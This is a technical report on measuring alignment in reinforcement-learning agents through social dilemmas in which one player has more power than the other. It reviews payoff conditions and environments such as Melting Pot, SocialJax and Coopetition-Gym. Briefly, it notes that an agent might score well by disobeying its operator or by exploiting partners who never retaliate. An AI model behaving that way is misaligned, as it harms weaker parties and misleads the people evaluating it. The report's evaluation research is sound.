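# Measuring alignment in reinforcement learning agents with social dilemmas of unequal power

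## What social dilemmas can show about an agent's alignment

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, though all of them do better if all cooperate. In overfishing, for example, each boat profits from one more haul, but the stock collapses if every boat takes one. Over the past decade, AI researchers have built simulated worlds with this structure, mostly to study when artificial agents come to cooperate. These worlds could also be used to test alignment. If an agent can gain at the expense of others, its behavior is some evidence of how much weight it gives them. That evidence is stronger when the agent has power over the others and little to fear from them, so a test suite would need dilemmas in which the participants have unequal power.

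### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Its return is the sum of its rewards over one episode, a single run of the environment from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy so that the return tends to rise. Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

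Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained their agents with deep Q-networks, a standard method. Each agent keeps a neural network that estimates the long-run reward Q(o, a) of taking action a on observation o. After acting, receiving reward r and observing o′, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

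Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ the agent can take next. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. The formula includes only the agent's own reward. If an agent trained this way leaves food for its neighbours, either leaving food has increased its own reward or it has not yet learned to take the food.

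A Markov game is the usual model of several agents sharing a world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function that specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. Agents usually see only part of the state. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, each agent saw 15 grid squares ahead and 10 to either side. Each learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment and not reasoning about what the other was learning.

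### The payoffs that make a dilemma

The simplest social dilemmas have two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe them. R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment each gets for mutual defection. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

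- R > P: players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: players prefer mutual cooperation to being the lone cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) quantifies the two motives, with greed as T − R and fear as P − S. In Leibo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), both equal 1. In their version of Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), greed is 1 and fear is −1, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but would rather cooperate with a defector than have both defect. In their Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), greed is −1 and fear is 1, so no player gains by betraying a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will.

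Leibo and colleagues label whole policies as cooperation or defection, because no single move in a simulated world means "cooperate". In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself and is useful only for keeping the apples to oneself, so a policy that fires often counts as defection and one that seldom fires counts as cooperation. The researchers set the thresholds, and a policy in between may count as neither. They then play the policies against one another and use the resulting returns as the values of R, S, T and P. If those values satisfy the conditions above, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma, meaning a social dilemma played out over many time steps.

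These definitions give both players the same four payoffs, R, S, T and P, so swapping the players changes nothing. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own four payoffs and requires the conditions to hold for every agent.

### An example with unequal power

The following game, invented for illustration, has a strong player and a weak player. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's payoff, by 6 if the strong player cooperates and by 2 if the weak player does. Each cell lists the strong player's payoff first.

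| | Weak cooperates | Weak defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cooperates** | 1, 5 | −1, 6 |
| **Strong defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

So the strong player has R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, while the weak player has R = 5, S = −1, T = 6 and P = 0. The conditions hold for both:

| Condition | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 1 > 0 | 5 > 0 |
| R > S | 1 > −1 | 5 > −1 |
| 2R > T + S | 2 > 1 | 10 > 5 |
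| Greed, T − R | 1 | 1 |
| Fear, P − S | 1 | 1 |

Both players face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same levels of greed and fear, but they differ in power, meaning the ability to affect the other's return. Starting from mutual cooperation, either player can gain 1 by defecting. The weak player loses 6 if the strong player defects, while the strong player loses only 2 if the weak player defects. The weak player earns more from mutual cooperation, 5 against 1, but it is still weak because nearly all it can hope to earn depends on the strong player's choice.

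*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses conditions that also refer to the group and apply to groups of any size. The total return must rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, each agent must do better by defecting in at least one situation, and every agent must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The example meets these conditions too. The strong player's cooperation adds 5 to the total and the weak player's adds 1, whatever the other does.

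### Two meanings of alignment

Whether a strong player that defects is misaligned depends on the definition of alignment. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a similar concept, direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of any harm to others. They contrast it with social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everybody the system affects.

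Two of their cases show the difference. In one, a developer wants a hiring program free of racial bias and deletes race from the training data, but the program uses names and addresses as substitutes and reproduces the bias. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what its operator wants. In the other, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what its operator wants but fails everyone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal and economic analysis, similarly criticises work that considers one AI agent and one person for leaving out the harm that agents do to third parties.

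A strong player in the example game resembles the recommendation system. If its operator wants the highest possible return, defecting is consistent with direct alignment but is a failure of social alignment. A suite of social dilemmas would mainly measure social alignment. It would reveal a failure of direct alignment only where the operator had asked the agent to consider others, through an instruction or a term in the reward, and the agent fell short. An agent told to look after its own interests could score well by disobeying, so a high score does not prove that an agent is safe to delegate to.

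The measurement would also be narrower than social alignment as Korinek and Balwit define it. A game has only a few other players, and the welfare of each is a known number. Outside a game, it is often unclear who is affected, let alone by how much.

### What equal players hide

Cooperation between equals can be in each player's own interest. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, with a probability δ of another round after each one, and each responds to a defection by never cooperating again. A player gets R in every round if it cooperates, or T once and P in every later round if it defects. A player that cares only about its own payoff therefore has no reason to defect when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

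If the example game were equal, with each player's cooperation worth 6 to the other, the threshold would be 1/6 for both. An entirely selfish player would then cooperate in almost any relationship likely to last, and its record would look just like that of a player that cared about its partner. Most standard environments have this problem because they give all agents the same abilities and rewards.

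When power is unequal again, the weak player's threshold stays at 1/6, but the strong player's rises to 1/2, because the most its partner can withhold is 2 per round. If δ is 1/3, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep a selfish weak player cooperating but not a selfish strong one. A strong player that cooperates anyway has some other reason. It may have regard for its partner, but it may also have failed to discover that defecting yields a higher payoff. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) approaches the same problem through evolutionary game theory and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

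Cooperating also requires less generosity from the strong player. Suppose a player values its own payoff plus w times the other's. In a single round, cooperating lowers the strong player's payoff by 1 and raises the weak player's by 6, so the strong player cooperates if w is above 1/6. The weak player gives up 1 to raise its partner's payoff by 2, so it needs a w above 1/2. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) states the general rule that harming a partner is still worthwhile to a player when the private gain exceeds the partner's loss multiplied by the weight on that loss. A strong player that understands the game and defects in a single round therefore has a w of at most 1/6. A weak player that does the same could still have a w of nearly 1/2, which would mean it cares considerably about its partner.

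This argument has two limits. First, retaliation matters to a trained agent only if its partners' policies respond to defection, and if the agent met such responses in training or can recognise them in play. If partners never react, even equal players can defect without risking retaliation. Second, the threat of retaliation depends on the game's payoffs. If the strong player's gain from its partner's cooperation falls from 2 to 1.1, its threshold for δ rises to about 0.91, and the threat becomes a much weaker deterrent. If the gain falls to 1, the strong player's R falls to 0, the same as its P, so it gains nothing from mutual cooperation and the game becomes a test of charity. Within this family of games, a designer can greatly reduce the strong player's prudential motive but cannot remove it without removing the dilemma too.

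### The parts of a suite

Turning this reasoning into a measurement would take five parts:

- Environments, meaning Markov games with a conflict between individual and collective interest. Collections such as Melting Pot, which *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced, and *SocialJax* (2025) already supply these.
- Asymmetry settings, the parameters that change how unequal the positions are. One value should make them equal, to give a baseline. The position with more power is the strong seat and the other the weak seat, and any agent can occupy either.
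- A validity check that the dilemma conditions still hold for each seat after a setting changes.
- Scores for how well the agents do together, how the returns fall between the seats, and how far an agent's conduct reflects regard for the others.
- A comparison procedure, which fixes who plays whom, puts every tested agent in both seats, and includes partners that it did not meet in training.

Literature searches in October 2026 found no published suite with all five. Demir and colleagues say that research on social dilemmas rarely addresses asymmetry, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, which studies societies of language models, finds that existing evaluations largely ignore unequal power.

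Several benchmarks address related questions. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built eight safety environments on biological and economic themes, including resource sharing between agents. MoralityGym, by Rosen, Singh, Gelo and colleagues, contains 98 trolley-style ethical problems. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* draws teams at random from a population of policies and records which agents improve their teams' performance. It scores agents as teams, so it tests coordination more than restraint under temptation. *OpenSocialJax*, by Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), is the newest suite of sequential social dilemmas. It draws its maps and hidden rules from tens of millions of configurations to test whether language models can work out the rules while adapting to one another. Its dilemma conditions compare the average return of cooperators with that of defectors, and these averages could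 hide a seat that no longer faces a dilemma.

Coopetition-Gym v1 is probably the closest in scale. It has twenty environments, including one that pairs a strong buyer with a weak supplier that has already sunk its investment. Adjustable coefficients set how much each agent depends on each other agent, and Pant and Yu rank 16 learning algorithms across the whole set. These coefficients make it hard to test for regard, though, because in the main reward mode they set how much a partner's payoff counts toward an agent's own reward. The more dependent agent is therefore already rewarded for its partner's gains. The private mode sets these weights to zero, but that also removes the unequal dependence. The platform's four evaluation methods don't include a fairness score or a check that the agent in each position faces a dilemma. One audit tests whether an agent gains by halving its cooperation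 while the others keep theirs unchanged, but only for the agent in one fixed position.

Demir and colleagues use fewer environments but include more of the other parts. They alter two well-known games to make four unequal variants, verify that each is a social dilemma, and report returns and behavior separately for each type of agent. The variants are fixed cases, without an adjustable setting that ranges from equality to extreme inequality. All the agents in a game are also trained together by the same method, so the results allow comparisons between training methods but don't show how an agent from one population would treat agents it hadn't trained with.

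## Existing environments that such a suite could build on

Researchers have used Coins, Commons Harvest and Clean Up for years to study cooperation between learning agents. A selfish agent takes its partner's property in Coins, uses up a shared stock in Commons Harvest and leaves shared work to others in Clean Up. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules of all three and of Daycare, a game with unequal roles. *SocialJax* contains faster versions of the first three.

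In all of these games, the agents move around a grid and see only an 11-by-11 window of it. In Melting Pot, this window covers nine rows ahead of the agent, one behind and five columns to either side. Agents can step in any of four directions or turn left or right. A Melting Pot agent receives the window as a colour image, while a SocialJax agent receives a grid of numbers that represent the objects.

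### Coins

Two players, each with its own colour, move around a room where coins appear in random places. Each coin is equally likely to be either player's colour. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A cooperator collects only coins of its own colour, while a defector collects every coin it can reach.

A rough calculation, not taken from either suite, shows that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose ten coins of each colour appear, the players collect all of them, and a coin that both want is equally likely to go to either. Two cooperators get 10 each. Two defectors collect ten coins each, but five of each player's coins are the other's colour, so each loses 10 and ends with 0. A defector paired with a cooperator gets 15 and leaves its partner with −5. So R = 10, S = −5, T = 15 and P = 0, and greed and fear both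 equal 5.

An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1, and the partner loses at least 2. An agent that values its partner's return more than half as much as its own will therefore leave the coin.

SocialJax measures cooperation here by the number of matching coins the agents collect, which can mislead; the share of their coins that match is a better measure. Pairs trained on their own rewards collected about 101 matching coins, against 164 for pairs trained on a shared reward, so by count they look more than half as cooperative. But their combined return was only 39. Each matching coin raises the pair's total by 1 and each mismatched coin lowers it by 1, so they must also have collected about 62 mismatched coins. About 62% of their coins therefore matched, compared with the 50% that ignoring colour would give.

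In Coins, Melting Pot gave high scores to agents that had not learned to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Random play earns a large negative return in this game, so every trained agent's score looked high. The researchers discovered that none of the agents had learned to cooperate when they watched them play.

### Commons Harvest

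Apples grow in patches, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The average waits below are calculated from the published probabilities and assume that the number of apples nearby stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
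| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

A patch that loses its last apple stays empty for the rest of the episode. An agent on its own has no reason to take that apple until near the end, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may take it first. Cooperating means leaving enough apples for the patch to recover. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game, so a group has some way to protect a patch from a greedy member.

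SocialJax measures cooperation by counting the apples left on the map. This works for agents that try to collect apples, but strongly altruistic agents can leave apples that nobody eats, which raises the count and lowers the group's return.

Of the three maps, the Open map has no internal walls. The Closed map has rooms of apples, each with a single entrance that one player can guard. On the Partnership map, guarding a room takes two players. A player who holds a room can harvest it carefully without worrying that someone else will strip it, so exclusion prevents overuse but leaves the players outside with little. Agapiou and colleagues point out that taking turns in the rooms could produce just as much with less inequality. They have never seen agents learn to do this, and Melting Pot's main score, the average return of the tested agents, would not reflect the drop in inequality if they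 did.

The Closed map is therefore already a game of unequal power, because some players start inside a room and others outside, even though all have the same abilities. A suite could treat the two starting points as the strong and weak seats, and use the Open map as a baseline.

### Clean Up

Seven players share an orchard and a river. Apples earn 1 each, but they stop growing if the river becomes too dirty. In the SocialJax version the river stays clean for 50 steps, and then at each step there is a 0.5 chance that another square becomes polluted. If f is the polluted share of the river, the chance that an apple grows back is

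P = α × (θ_d − f) / (θ_d − θ_r), kept between 0 and α

where α is the maximum growth rate, θ_d is the pollution level at which growth stops and θ_r the level at which growth reaches its maximum. (The SocialJax text calls θ_d the lower of the two thresholds, but pollution slows growth only if θ_d is the higher.)

Cleaning earns no reward in itself. It also works only at short range, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean while the others eat. Players can fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps, which lets them punish free riders. SocialJax measures cooperation by counting the squares that players clean.

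This dilemma is hard for selfish learners. Of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained, only those rewarded for the group's average return did significantly better than random.

Measures of cooperation in Clean Up should account for whether the river needs cleaning, because a low count of cleaned squares is sometimes good for everybody. In one Melting Pot test, three tested players join four others who clean constantly, rarely eat and never retaliate. The group does best if the three newcomers just eat, and an agent that cleaned out of habit would waste its time.

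### Daycare and other games with roles

The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players see and act in the same way. The second version added roles, which determine what a player can observe and do. It has more than 50 environments and more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario pairs an environment with a background population of fixed agents that the tested agents did not meet in training.

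Daycare comes closest to what a suite of unequal dilemmas needs. A parent and a child share a map where red and yellow fruit grows on trees and shrubs. The parent can pick from both and gets the same reward from either colour. The child can reach only the shrubs and can eat only one colour. All fruit looks the same to the parent, so it doesn't know which kind the child needs. The child can't tell trees from shrubs, but it can show which fruit it wants by trying to pick it.

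If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps. The parent gets no reward from fruit until the child returns. Both players can see how long it has been since the child last ate.

The tantrum gives the weaker player a limited threat. A parent that maximizes only its own return needs the child to eat once every 200 steps and gains nothing by feeding it more often. One could therefore measure how much fruit the parent provides beyond that minimum at the expense of its own eating, though Agapiou and colleagues do not propose this. A small surplus might be a safety margin, but a large one would be hard to explain without some regard for the child.

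It is unclear whether Daycare is a social dilemma for both players. Agapiou and colleagues compare it to an assistance game, in which a helper and the person it helps share a single reward. In Daycare the rewards are strongly coupled but not equal, so the parent has some temptation to defect. The doubt is about the child, because it is hard to say what would count as defection by the child.

In Softmax's *Daycare*, a separate version for competing AI policies, the parent earns reward only when the child eats, so the parent faces no temptation. That makes it a good test of whether an agent can infer what another wants, but not of whether it cares, because a selfish parent would try just as hard as a caring one.

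Other Melting Pot games with different roles suit the purpose less well:

- In Predator-Prey, predators have a higher top speed but tire sooner, and prey can shelter in tall grass or defend themselves in groups. Predators earn reward only by eating prey, so the two roles have no way to cooperate for mutual gain.
- Hidden Agenda sets one impostor, who knows everyone's role, against four crewmates who don't. One side's reward is the other's loss.
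- In Fruit Market, apple farmers are better at picking apples but earn more from eating bananas, and banana farmers are the reverse. Both gain from trade, and neither role has a built-in advantage over the other.
- The roles in Bach or Stravinsky differ in which of two outcomes they prefer.
- Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players who earn 2 for berries of their favourite colour and 1 for others. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates the map. By default eight players prefer red and eight prefer green, so neither group is stronger.

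Allelopathic Harvest would be the easiest of these to adapt, because changing the relative sizes of the groups changes their power. One test scenario already places four players who prefer red among twelve who plant green.

A broader limitation of Melting Pot as a test of alignment is that its main score rewards exploiting a partner who won't retaliate. In Coins, for example, a tested agent that meets an unconditional cooperator scores highest by taking all the coins. Agapiou and colleagues suggest secondary measures that would detect this harm, including the background players' average return and the inequality among them.

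### SocialJax

SocialJax has nine environments: Coins, the three maps of Commons Harvest, Clean Up and four others.

Coop Mining offers iron ore, which a player can mine alone for a reward of 1, and gold ore, which gives each miner 8 but requires two to four players to mine it within three steps. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when a player gives it away. This can happen twice, so one raw token can become nine, but a player who gives tokens away has to trust others to reciprocate. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, four players gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two of them interact, their rewards depend on the mix of tokens each holds.

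The fourth, Mushrooms, looks like the most direct test of generosity. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater, who also can't move for 20 steps. But eating a blue mushroom can make red and green ones grow back, and the eater may benefit from those later, so it is not a pure gift.

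Several rules differ from those in Melting Pot, where, for instance, gold ore needs exactly two miners and blue mushrooms take 10 steps to digest. Scores from the two suites are therefore not directly comparable, even for games with the same name.

The main attraction of SocialJax is speed. Its developers report that a billion steps of training in Coins take less than 3 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 14 CPU cores. On the same hardware, Melting Pot took about 150 hours with RLlib, a standard training library, and about 1,300 hours with another, Stable-Baselines3. For Clean Up, SocialJax was 50 to 140 times as fast as Melting Pot.

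SocialJax gets its speed from running thousands of copies of a game at once. A single copy of Coins runs at about 2,000 steps per second, slower than the original's 12,000, but 4,096 copies together run at 3.4 million. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to watch a few games, but it would greatly help a suite with adjustable inequality, because agents may need retraining at every setting. For Coins, five training runs at each of five settings would take about three days of computing at the reported SocialJax speed, and more than five months with Melting Pot and RLlib.

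SocialJax includes little that would help model positions of unequal power. It describes some players on the Closed map as collecting apples and others as preventing overharvesting, but all agents have the same field of view. A designer would have to add the unequal abilities.

### Coopetition-Gym

Pant and Yu released Coopetition-Gym v1 in May 2026. At each step in its environments, which have no map, an agent chooses a single number, its level of cooperation, and formulas determine the payoffs. The name comes from "coopetition", a management research term for relationships in which firms cooperate and compete at the same time.

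Pant and Yu group the twenty environments into four classes, which cover mutual dependence, trust and reputation, collective action, and reciprocity. They modelled four environments on real cases, including the LCD partnership between Samsung and Sony and Apple's App Store, and report validation scores from 81.7% to 98.3%. The scores measure how well the model reproduces the historical relationships, so they are not evidence about how trained agents would treat a weaker partner.

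The coefficients of dependence form a matrix, with a separate entry for each direction of a relationship. They are a poor way to vary inequality because they also build in regard for partners in the main reward mode, integrated, and the private mode removes both effects. A third mode, cooperative, moves rewards towards a team objective.

Order of play may be a better source of inequality. The software lets agents move at the same time or in turn, and an agent that moves second can see what the first has done. A designer could give one agent this advantage without changing anyone's reward.

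The formulas have two advantages over a grid world. Cooperation is a number, so nobody has to decide which behaviour counts as cooperation. A designer can also calculate the payoffs exactly and check the dilemma conditions for each seat before training any agents. But agents in these environments don't have to notice that someone is in need or work out how to help.

Pant and Yu also supply 110 policies that do not learn, 101 of which each choose a fixed level of cooperation. These policies could serve as partners whose behavior is known. In the main part of their study, Pant and Yu trained all 16 learning algorithms on every environment and reward mode, with seven runs of each combination. The whole study cost about $10,500 in computing.

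### The Alignment League Benchmark

Softmax, an independent research lab, began the Alignment League Benchmark with the game Cogs vs Clips, in which a team of agents gathers resources, manages energy and defends its production from a hostile swarm. The agents can communicate only through movement and a few visual symbols. They share one score, so none can gain at its teammates' expense.

Softmax's *CoGames*, the page for its original software package, listed Cogs vs Clips as the only game. Softmax's *cogames* (2026), a notice released at the end of May, announces that a platform called Coworld has replaced that package and explains that the old game configurations depended on infrastructure that no longer exists. In August 2026, Softmax's *Division standings* listed Cogs vs Clips among 44 games on the new platform, most of them competitive, including versions of Catan, StarCraft and capture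 the flag.

Some of the newer games are closer to social dilemmas or give players unequal roles. In Softmax's *Ledger*, eight language-model players meet in pairs over 14 rounds and keep the same names throughout. Half the pairings are prisoner's dilemmas, and the rest are games of trust and of dividing a sum. In Softmax's *Firm*, one manager is in charge of four workers. The workers can see the machines, but only the manager can see what the factory is able to sell. The platform assigns these roles at random, so no entrant can choose to be the manager. In another game, *Cogsul*, players elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. This gives the consul considerable power, but only one player can win, so a consul who shares generously helps its rivals to beat it.

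Softmax runs these as live leagues, with continuing rounds and updated standings. An agent's rank therefore depends on which other agents have entered, and it could rise or fall even if the agent's policy stayed the same. To compare agents over several years, a suite would need to keep a fixed set of opponents.

### What each suite offers

SocialJax would probably be the most practical base, because a suite with adjustable inequality requires a lot of training. It would need unequal seats added, and it could adopt Melting Pot's use of unfamiliar partners. The table summarizes the suites' own documentation.

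| Suite | Dilemmas | Unequal seats | Adjustable inequality | Fairness scores | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot 2.0, by Agapiou and colleagues | Yes, along with purely competitive and purely cooperative games | Yes, through roles and starting positions | Only by changing the mix of roles | Inequality among background players, as a proposed secondary measure | Yes, in more than 250 scenarios |
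| *SocialJax* | Yes, in all nine environments | Collectors and guards on one map, with the same field of view | None described | None described | Only in its dilemma check, which mixes separately trained agents |
| Coopetition-Gym v1, by Pant and Yu | Mixed motives in all twenty environments | Yes, through unequal dependence | Yes, but the same weights enter the integrated reward | None described | 110 policies that do not learn, available as partners |
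| Alignment League Benchmark and later games, by Softmax | Not within teams in Cogs vs Clips; yes in Ledger | Yes, in Firm and Daycare | None described | None described | Yes, through random teams and open leagues |

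## Settings that give one agent more power than another

A designer can make two seats unequal without giving either more power. For instance, doubling the value of one agent's apples raises its return but doesn't make it better able to help or harm its neighbours. A suite therefore needs settings that change power itself, and a way to measure how much power each seat has.

### When a dilemma is asymmetric

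Demir and colleagues define asymmetry through the four payoffs R, S, T and P. In a Markov game, each payoff is an agent's expected return from a given state onward when all the other agents either cooperate or defect. A sequential social dilemma is asymmetric if two agents differ in at least one of these payoffs in at least one state and the dilemma conditions still hold.

This definition includes cases in which power is equal. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first offender serves 1 year if both stay silent, 3 if only he stays silent, 0 if only he confesses and 2 if both confess. In the same positions, the repeat offender serves 6, 8, 5 and 7 years. The dilemma is asymmetric because all four of his payoffs differ from the first offender's. But either prisoner adds exactly two years to the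 other's sentence by confessing, so they have equal power even though the repeat offender is worse off.

The definition also does not identify which agent has the advantage. In some of the games that Demir and colleagues collect from earlier research, one agent earns more than the other when facing a defector but less when facing a cooperator.

The definition can also miss a difference in power, because it depends on which policies the designer labels as cooperation and defection. Suppose the defectors in Commons Harvest strip the apple patches but never fire the beam. Giving one agent a wider beam would then leave all four payoffs unchanged, even though that agent could do more harm.

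### What a setting can change

The table gives one possible parameter for each kind of asymmetry. Demir and colleagues use the equal values for rewards, penalties, views and time-outs as defaults, and the unequal rewards also come from their work. The other entries are illustrations.

| What changes | Parameter | Equal seats | Unequal seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Harvest: reward for an apple | 1 for all | 1.5 and 0.5 |
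| Effects of actions | Coins: what a player loses when the other takes its coin | 2 for both | 3 if the strong seat takes it, 1 if the weak seat does |
| Order of play | Coins: chance that the strong seat gets a coin both reach at once | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rights to a resource | Harvest: share of patches where only the strong seat can pick | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information | Harvest: size of the weak seat's view | 11 by 11 | 5 by 5 |
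| Ability to exclude | Harvest: steps that a hit removes an agent | 25 for all | 50 if the strong seat fires, 10 if the weak seat does |

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts differences between agents into five classes: what an agent observes, how the world affects it, how it affects the world, what earns it reward, and what policy it follows. A policy belongs to the agent rather than to the position it plays, so a test suite has to keep policy differences out of its settings. Order of play has no class of its own because all agents in the paper's model act simultaneously.

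Whether moving first is an advantage depends on the game. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use for Chicken, a selfish first mover defects. The second mover's best response is to cooperate, so the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. In their Stag Hunt, the first mover cooperates, the second follows, and both get 4. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish second mover defects whatever it sees, so the order doesn't change the outcome. The order does affect how an observer should interpret a defection, because a second mover that has seen its partner cooperate can't be defecting out of fear.

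Owning more of a resource can also make a player more vulnerable. Suppose that 15 of the 20 coins in a game of Coins are red and 5 are blue, and that, as in the earlier estimate, the players split equally any coins that both want. If both cooperate, red gets 15 and blue gets 5. If only blue defects, red drops to −7.5, a loss of 22.5. If only red defects, blue drops to −2.5, a loss of 7.5. Red has more to lose because nothing stops blue from taking its coins. The reserved patches in the table avoid this problem because the environment prevents a weak seat from picking apples there, while the strong seat can still strip the shared patches.

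Narrowing the weaker agent's view gives it less information, but also makes its role harder to play well. A low return might then reflect the agent's poor view of the map more than anything its partner did. The effect also depends on the map. In the version of Coins that Demir and colleagues use, every agent can see the whole grid, so a wider view would add nothing.

The length of the time-out affects how well an agent can retaliate. In Harvest episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent removed for 25 steps misses 2.5% of the episode. If hits from the weaker agent remove the stronger one for only 10 steps, the stronger agent loses just 1% of the episode when the weaker one retaliates. A role such as boss or king would give one agent several of these powers.

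### The variants that Demir and colleagues built

Demir and colleagues use five types of agent. A standard agent earns 1 for each coin or apple, a low-reward agent earns 0.5, and a high-reward agent earns 1.5. They chose these multipliers to make the asymmetry visible without destabilising training. A wide-zap agent fires a beam that covers a larger area. After a spawn-biased agent takes one of its partner's coins, only coins of the agent's own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

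They combine these types in four games:

- Coins with one high-reward and one low-reward agent
- Harvest with five high-reward and five low-reward agents
- Coins with one standard and one spawn-biased agent
- Harvest with five standard and five wide-zap agents

The reward version of Coins also changes the penalties. When its partner takes its coin, a high-reward agent loses 3 and a low-reward agent loses 1, instead of the usual 2. Gains and losses are therefore both 1.5 times their usual size for a high-reward agent and half their usual size for a low-reward agent.

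### Why unequal rewards are not unequal power

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant c multiplies its return by c, whatever policies the agents follow. If one policy gave a higher return than another before the change, it still does. A purely selfish agent therefore has the same best choices against any partner.

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes its best responses. It therefore also preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. The extra five years in the prisoners' example are such a constant. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that no other transformation that acts on each player and strategy separately always preserves these equilibria. In a Markov game, adding a constant to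 the reward at every step also leaves best responses and equilibria unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it gives agents a reason to prolong or shorten episodes.

The earlier estimate for Coins, with ten coins of each colour, shows the effect of scaling:

| Agent | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −5 | 15 | 0 |
| High-reward | 15 | −7.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
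| Low-reward | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Under the earlier formula for repeated play, a selfish agent of any of the three types would cooperate once the chance of another round reached 1/3. The threat of retaliation is equally strong for all three.

The high-reward agent loses 22.5 if its partner defects, and the low-reward agent loses 7.5. This difference comes entirely from the scale on which each agent's return is recorded. The low-reward agent doesn't have more power, even though its defection causes the larger loss, because it has no actions that the high-reward agent lacks.

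That scale does matter to an agent with some regard for its partner. If the penalty is the only drawback of taking a coin, a standard agent leaves its partner's coins when w, the weight it gives to its partner's return, is above 1/2. A low-reward agent gains 0.5 and its partner loses 3, so it needs a w of only 1/6. A high-reward agent gains 1.5 and its partner loses 1, so it has to value its partner's return one and a half times as much as its own. The same behavior would therefore indicate very different levels of regard in the two agents, even though they have equal power. Dividing each agent's return by its multiplier would solve this problem but also turn the game back into ordinary Coins.

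The rescaling argument applies to an agent's best choices, which training may not find. Larger rewards produce larger corrections to a neural network, so two agents with the same learning rate can learn at different speeds. A game can also have several equilibria, and training may settle on one that favours either type. When Demir and colleagues trained each agent on its own rewards in Harvest, the low-reward agents fired more often, even though they had no new incentive to fire under the multipliers.

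### Changes to what agents can do

The wider beam changes the game's rules but not its rewards. From the same position, a wide-zap agent can hit targets that a standard agent would miss, so it can more easily drive rivals off a patch or punish one that overharvests. If all the agents cooperate and nobody fires, the two types do equally well, so returns alone would not show that the wide-zap agent still has more power.

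The spawn-biased agent's power is useful against a cooperator but can backfire against a defector. After it steals a coin, all new coins belong to it for 25 steps. A cooperator collects only coins of its own colour, so it has nothing to collect during that time, while the spawn-biased agent can take every coin that appears. A defector takes coins of either colour, so it does much better, and the spawn-biased agent loses 2 points for each of its coins that the defector takes.

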